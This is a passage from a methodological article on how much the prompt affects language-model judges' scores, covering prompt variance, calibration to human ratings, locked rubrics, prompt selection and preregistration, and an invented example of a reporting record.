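With the invented variances and 100 texts, the true standard error is 0.24 points, but resampling the texts gives an estimate of only 0.08. With 1,000 texts, the true standard error is still 0.23, while the resampled estimate falls to 0.03. Adding texts narrows the interval without bringing the average much closer to what other prompts would give. Using five prompts on 100 texts would reduce the true standard error to 0.12.

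Messing showed the consequence using judgments of 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers. With samples of 2,000 pairs, intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

An interval that resamples only texts is still correct for a claim about one exact prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states that its intervals cover the choice of test scenarios but not the wording of the prompt.

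Estimates of the prompt variance are uncertain when there are few prompts. In Kishore's simulation, the estimate from four prompts was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

### Ranges that grow with every prompt

Many studies report the gap between the highest and lowest results across prompts. This gap tends to grow as researchers try more prompts, even if the judge is no more sensitive to them. In the invented example, the prompts' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.22. If they follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 0.25 points with two prompts, 0.52 with five and 0.84 with 20. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way, so it allows a fairer comparison between studies with different numbers of prompts.

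Someone who tries many set-ups and publishes only the best result benefits from the same effect. Messing estimates that if one judge with one prompt decided the matches, submitting 27 versions of a model and reporting only the winner would add 56 points to its Elo rating. Averaging over five prompts and three judges reduced the estimated gain to 32 points.

### Unreadable answers

A scoring program that misses some of the answers can make a model look far more sensitive to the prompt than it is. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models multiple-choice science questions. Average accuracy was 79.6% with ordinary prompts and 14.2% with one that requested step-by-step reasoning. But the scoring program checked for the answer only at the start of the reply or the start of its last line, and the models often put it in the middle of a sentence.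 Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised accuracy to 75.5%, which removed about 94% of the apparent loss.

Messing found a similar problem with a prompt that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, so many replies ended before giving one. Counting these replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

Recording an unreadable score as zero makes the same mistake with ratings. Leaving such scores out can also distort a comparison, as with Phi-3's invalid answers on the essays. Before interpreting any difference in scores, the researcher should therefore compare the share of unreadable answers for each prompt and check whether the same texts are missing from each.

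## Reducing prompt effects and reporting what remains

A researcher who has measured how much a judge's scores depend on the prompt can try to reduce that dependence. The available remedies work on different errors:

| Remedy | Error it can reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average over several prompts | Differences between wordings, orders or scale directions | More model calls |
| Lock the scoring procedure | Changes in the instructions from one text to the next | Preparation and longer prompts |
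| Calibrate to human ratings | Scores that are too high, too low or too bunched | Human ratings of some texts |
| Fix the prompt before seeing results | Selection of a convenient answer | Less freedom to revise the prompt |

### Averaging over orders and directions

Xu and colleagues tested whether shuffling the list of score levels and averaging the scores improves agreement with people. They compared ten different orders with ten runs of the ordinary order, so both methods used the same number of calls. On stories and news summaries, scores averaged over different orders correlated clearly better with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge model and dataset, and clearly worse in none. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on the summaries.

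Ten orders are rarely necessary. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Repeating the ordinary order ten times gave only 8% of the gain, because the repeats at temperature 0 were nearly identical.

The results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that averaging helps only judges with a strong preference for certain positions. Qwen3.5-9B had one of the weakest preferences and still gained 0.050 on the summaries, while Gemma-3-12B had one of the strongest and gained nothing on the stories. Some of the benefit probably comes from finer scores, since averaging over different orders breaks ties that identical runs leave in place. If so, an expected score computed from token probabilities could provide part of the benefit with a single call.

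Kim and colleagues had each text scored on both the ordinary scale and a reversed one, converted the reversed score back to the ordinary scale, and averaged the two. This raised agreement with human ratings of individual texts in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, by up to 0.040 in Kendall's tau. Using both scales also doubled the number of model calls, so the fair comparison is with two runs that use the same scale direction.

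The researchers made that comparison for four judges on five benchmarks. Mixing the directions was clearly better than two ordinary runs in 4 of the 20 settings and clearly worse in 2. It was never clearly better than two reversed runs. With Gemma on RewardBench, for example, the mixture was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary runs but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed runs. Averaging both directions protects against having picked the worse one, but there is little evidence that their errors cancel, which would require the errors to be equally large and opposite after mapping.

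### Errors that all the prompts share

Suppose every prompt in a family gives a text a score that is wrong by a shared amount *B*, plus an amount *dᵢ* that is particular to prompt *i*. The error of the average over *n* prompts is:

error of the average = B + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

More prompts shrink the second term if the individual errors vary around zero, but they leave *B* unchanged.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports a case in which the prompts shared a large error. Mistral classified texts by their stance on abortion. It labelled 37.1% as opposed when the prompt emphasised safety and 53.9% when the prompt requested step-by-step reasoning, and the results for the other prompts fell in between. The share in the human labels was 67.5%, so any average of these results is at least 13.6 percentage points too low. The agreement between several of the prompts could also make a wrong figure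 look trustworthy.

Shared errors can arise when a model keeps its own idea of the construct regardless of the definition in the prompt, as many judges did with the altered definitions of safety. Researchers at Caltech tested nine models on five toxicity datasets with different definitions, and they warn that this idea may lean towards the majority's interpretation instead of the one a task requires. Averaging over different models sometimes helps because their errors can go in opposite directions, as those of Mistral and another model did for hate speech, but only human ratings can show whether they do.

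### A locked scoring procedure

Another approach is to turn the rubric into a fixed procedure before scoring any texts. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULERS, which does this in three stages.

1. **Locking.** A language model converts the rubric into a list of traits, a checklist of about 20 items, descriptions of the score boundaries, and rules about evidence. A program saves the result with a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Every text then gets the same instructions.
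2. **Scoring with evidence.** The program divides the text into numbered sentences. The judge answers each checklist item with 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies quotations. The program checks that each quotation really occurs in the sentence cited.
3. **Mapping to the human scale.** A regression learns from 200 human-scored texts how to combine the trait scores. The program then adjusts the results so that their distribution matches that of the human scores.

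Suppose a trait has five checklist items and the judge answers 2, 1, 2, 0 and 1. The total is 6 out of a possible 10, or 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, the trait score is 1 + 0.6 · 5 = 4.

Locking prevents the instructions from drifting between texts, but it doesn't make them correct. If the model misreads the rubric in the first stage, the error affects every score. Locking also doesn't show how much the scores would change with another equally faithful checklist. The quotation check can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but the quotation may still not support the judge's answer.

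#### Where it won and where it didn't

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other methods on four collections of texts, using four judges from OpenAI and Meta. RULERS agreed best with human scores in 14 of the 16 combinations. The two exceptions were the Llama judges on SummHF, a collection of summaries. With the larger Llama, a checklist method called CheckEval had a weighted kappa of 0.461 and RULERS had 0.445.

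The main comparison favours RULERS because the other methods didn't use the 200 human scores. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the researchers also applied the third stage to the other methods' final scores, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | Best other method, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0: student essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
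| DREsS: essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| WebNLG: sentences written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |
| SummHF: summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |

The lead remains large for essays but is small for WebNLG and within the margin of uncertainty for summaries. With only 100 human scores, calibrated direct scoring did better than RULERS on the summaries (0.374 against 0.339).

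This comparison is still not quite equal, because the regression received several trait scores per text for RULERS but only one final score for the other methods. With RULERS, it could therefore learn how much weight human graders give each trait, which may explain much of the advantage on essays. Removing the locked checklist lowered agreement on ASAP 2.0 only from 0.708 to 0.677, and removing the quotations lowered it to 0.683, so most of the lead over calibrated direct scoring must come from something else. Giving the regression separate trait scores from an ordinary prompt would test whether the trait scores explain it.

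RULERS used two to four times as many tokens per text as direct scoring. For many projects, human ratings will cost more than the tokens.

### Fitting scores to human ratings

The simplest calibration is a straight line fitted to texts that both people and the judge have rated:

calibrated score = a + b · judge's score

For Judge B in the first section, whose scores were always one point too low, the best line has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Judge A's scores were unrelated to the readers', so the best line has *b* = 0 and gives every text the readers' average score. Calibration corrects strictness and spread, but a straight line with positive *b* leaves the ranking unchanged.

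There is also a choice between small errors and a realistic spread. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the human scores and *r* the judge's correlation with them. A least-squares line produces scores with a standard deviation of only r·s. A line that instead matches the human mean and standard deviation has larger errors:

mean squared error of the least-squares line = s² · (1 − r²)

mean squared error of the matching line = 2s² · (1 − r)

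With r = 0.5, these are 0.75s² and s². Giving every text the average human score would also produce an error of s², so the matched scores are no closer to the human ones than a constant would be, although they still contain information about the ranking. Matching makes sense when a cut-off has to select about as many texts as human raters would. The similarity between the two distributions is not evidence of accuracy, because matching guarantees it.

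Calibrating each prompt separately removes constant differences in strictness between prompts, but not differences in which texts each prompt scores relatively high. Changing the prompt or the model version requires fitting the calibration line again.

Human ratings can also go into the prompt as worked examples. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether students' chemistry answers met each criterion. With five graded examples, its accuracy on 819 decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples fixed 54 errors and introduced 32. The researchers took the examples from a separate set of answers, so the gain doesn't come from showing the model the answers it was about to grade.

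### Choosing a prompt for one task

A team with human ratings can also try several prompts and keep the most accurate one. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) looked for a prompt that works everywhere and didn't find one. They varied how much of the rubric the prompt contained, whether it described the usual distribution of marks, and whether the model marked directly, criterion by criterion or after choosing a grade band. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked 153 psychology essays from three British universities with all 27 combinations.

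The amount of rubric in the prompt explained 57% of the variance in error between prompts for Gemini but had no significant effect for the other two models. The marking method mattered most for GPT (35%) and Claude (32%), and the distribution of marks mattered only for Claude (24%). The confidence intervals are wide, for example 29% to 78% for Gemini and 8% to 60% for GPT. The researchers also analysed each model separately, so an effect could be significant for one model and not for another even if its size is similar in both. The study gives good reason to doubt that one prompt design works best for every model, but it doesn't firmly establish how the models differ.

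The best combination also changed with the university. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in marks out of 100:

| University | Best combination | Worst combination | Average mark for every essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

The paper attributes the gap between the best and worst combinations to the prompt, but at every university those two combinations also used different models. The best combinations beat giving every essay the average mark by 0.6 to 1.7 points, and luck could account for part of that. If 81 combinations were equally accurate and their measured errors varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would look about 1.2 points better than it really was.

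The remedy is to choose the prompt on some of the texts and report its accuracy on others. Corsi and colleagues have set aside 611 essays for this purpose but haven't used them yet. If several texts come from one writer, they should all go into the same group. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the prompt suits writers whose texts were used to choose it.

### Choosing the prompt by its result

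Researchers can legitimately choose a prompt because its scores agree with human ratings, but not because it produces the finding they hoped for. Readers of the finished paper can't easily tell which reason determined the choice.

Suppose two groups don't differ, and each prompt has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. A researcher who tries ten prompts with independent errors will find at least one significant difference 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Scores from different prompts on the same texts have similar errors, which lowers this figure. But a prompt can be biased against one group. If it leads the judge to treat slang as anger, teenagers will seem angrier than adults, and collecting more texts will only make the false result look more certain.

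In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. Where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

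These figures describe what a determined researcher could do with all 18 models, including some very small ones. With only the seven best models, a false difference was still possible in 69.7% of cases. Honest researchers face a risk too, since Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over the prompts, produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Some of these conflicts are minor, because changing only a few labels can move a result from just above the 5% threshold to just below it.

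Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choices contributed less than 1% of the explained variance in errors, compared with 21% for the task. No style of prompt reliably reduced errors, though changing the wording could still change an individual result. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, but such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also controlled false positives, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

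#### Deciding in advance

Researchers who preregister a study publish the hypothesis, prompt and analysis before collecting the scores, which removes the opportunity to choose them based on the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that requires the complete prompt, the exact model version, the settings and the rules for handling malformed answers. The template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. If a judge scores the results, its prompt and version belong in the template as well.

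To show the need for this, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it. The results ranged from a strong pull towards the number to a strong push away from it. The versions used different models and questions as well as different prompts, so the range isn't due to wording alone.

Model calls are so cheap that a researcher could secretly run the study first and then preregister the prompt that gave the best results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes committing to an analysis with a model that hasn't been released yet, so that nobody can tune the prompt on it beforehand. But a prompt developed on one model may work poorly on the next.

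The other protection is to report every prompt. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose exact prompts as they disclose code and data, and show the results of all reasonable analyses. The two protections work well together, with the researcher naming one main prompt in advance and reporting the rest of the family beside it. Neither protects against an error that every prompt shares.

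### Five kinds of evidence for a psychological score

Agreement with a questionnaire is only one test of a psychological measure, and a poor one if the questionnaire is unreliable. In October 2026, Jeong and colleagues proposed a framework with five domains and applied it to their scores for call centre workers' voice diaries:

| Domain | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Score 200 entries five times with the same prompt | Average intraclass correlation of 0.94 for a single run |
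| Agreement with another method | Compare the scores with LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists | Correlations from 0.08 (anxiety) to 0.79 (social references) |
| Link to daily life | Relate the scores to stress ratings from the same day | 12 of 13 features followed changes within a person |
| Added value | Predict daily stress with and without the scores | Explained variance rose from 13.2% to 30.4%, against 16.9% with LIWC |
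| Expert review | Have three experts compare unlabelled profiles and examine errors | Experts preferred the model's profile to LIWC's in 261 of 312 decisions |

In the third domain, physical complaints rose on a person's more stressful days, but people who complained more overall didn't report more stress. A single correlation would mix these two relationships together. A score like this may be useful for following one person over time but not for comparing people.

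Some of the results overstate how well the model performs. The researchers asked participants to describe their stress and then rate it immediately afterwards, so a judge could do well just by using what people had said about it. The experts saw only entries on which the two methods disagreed strongly. LIWC was run on a machine translation from Korean, which makes the low correlation for anxiety hard to interpret.

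Jeong and colleagues recommend that anyone moving to a new setting keep the five domains, rewrite the constructs and anchors, and repeat the tests. They didn't establish whether the scores distinguish stress from neighbouring constructs. They also used only one prompt, so the repeatability of 0.94 doesn't show whether another wording would have changed the scores. Adding a family of equivalent prompts to the first domain would test this.

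### A reporting record

A short record can give readers what they need to judge how far a result depends on the prompt. In this invented study, a researcher asks whether nurses are more irritable after night shifts than after day shifts. Each of 400 nurses wrote one diary entry, half of them after a night shift. This is the exact main prompt:

> Rate the irritability the writer shows in this diary entry. Judge only this entry.
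>
> 1 = something goes wrong and the writer stays patient
>
> 2 = the writer is annoyed but does not act on it
>
> 3 = the writer snaps at someone, argues or complains
>
> X = nothing in the entry tests the writer's patience
>
> If several levels fit, choose the highest. Answer with 1, 2, 3 or X and nothing else.
>
> Entry: [text of the entry]

The rest of the record fits in a table:

| Item | Entry in the record |
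|---|---|
| Model version | Full version name from the provider; all calls made on 3 and 4 November 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 0; no system prompt; no written reasoning; the reported score is the model's answer |
| Scale | Whole numbers from 1 to 3; X left out of averages |
| History | Four drafts tried on 50 other entries; main prompt chosen for agreement with human readers; no other model tried |
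| Commitment | Prompt, hypothesis and analysis published before scoring the 400 entries |
| Prompt family | Main prompt and five rewordings; three people accepted all of them as equivalent |
| Repeat baseline | Two runs of the main prompt gave the same answer for 96% of entries |
| Agreement across prompts | Rewordings gave the same answer as the main prompt for 88% of entries on average |
| Main result | Night shift minus day shift: 0.21 points (95% interval from resampling nurses: 0.06 to 0.36) |
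| Range of results | 0.14, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.25 with the six prompts; standard deviation 0.04 |
| Human reference | Two readers, unaware of the shifts, rated 100 of the 400 entries; weighted kappa 0.74 between readers and 0.68 between judge and readers |
| Judge's error by group | 0.11 points too low after night shifts and 0.13 too low after day shifts |
| Entries without a score | X for 22 entries after night shifts and 38 after day shifts |
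| Failures | 9 unreadable answers in 4,800 calls; 7 readable on a second attempt; the other 2 left out, both from the fourth prompt |

The judge is slightly too lenient, but by nearly the same amount in both groups, so this error hardly affects the difference between them. The unequal number of X answers is a bigger concern, because if the extra 16 nurses with an X after day shifts had a calm day, the comparison leaves out some of the effect of night shifts on how often anything goes wrong.

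The paper's abstract should also report the difference and its range across prompts, both taken from the record: "Irritability was 0.21 points higher after night shifts on a three-point scale, and between 0.14 and 0.25 points higher with six equivalent prompts."
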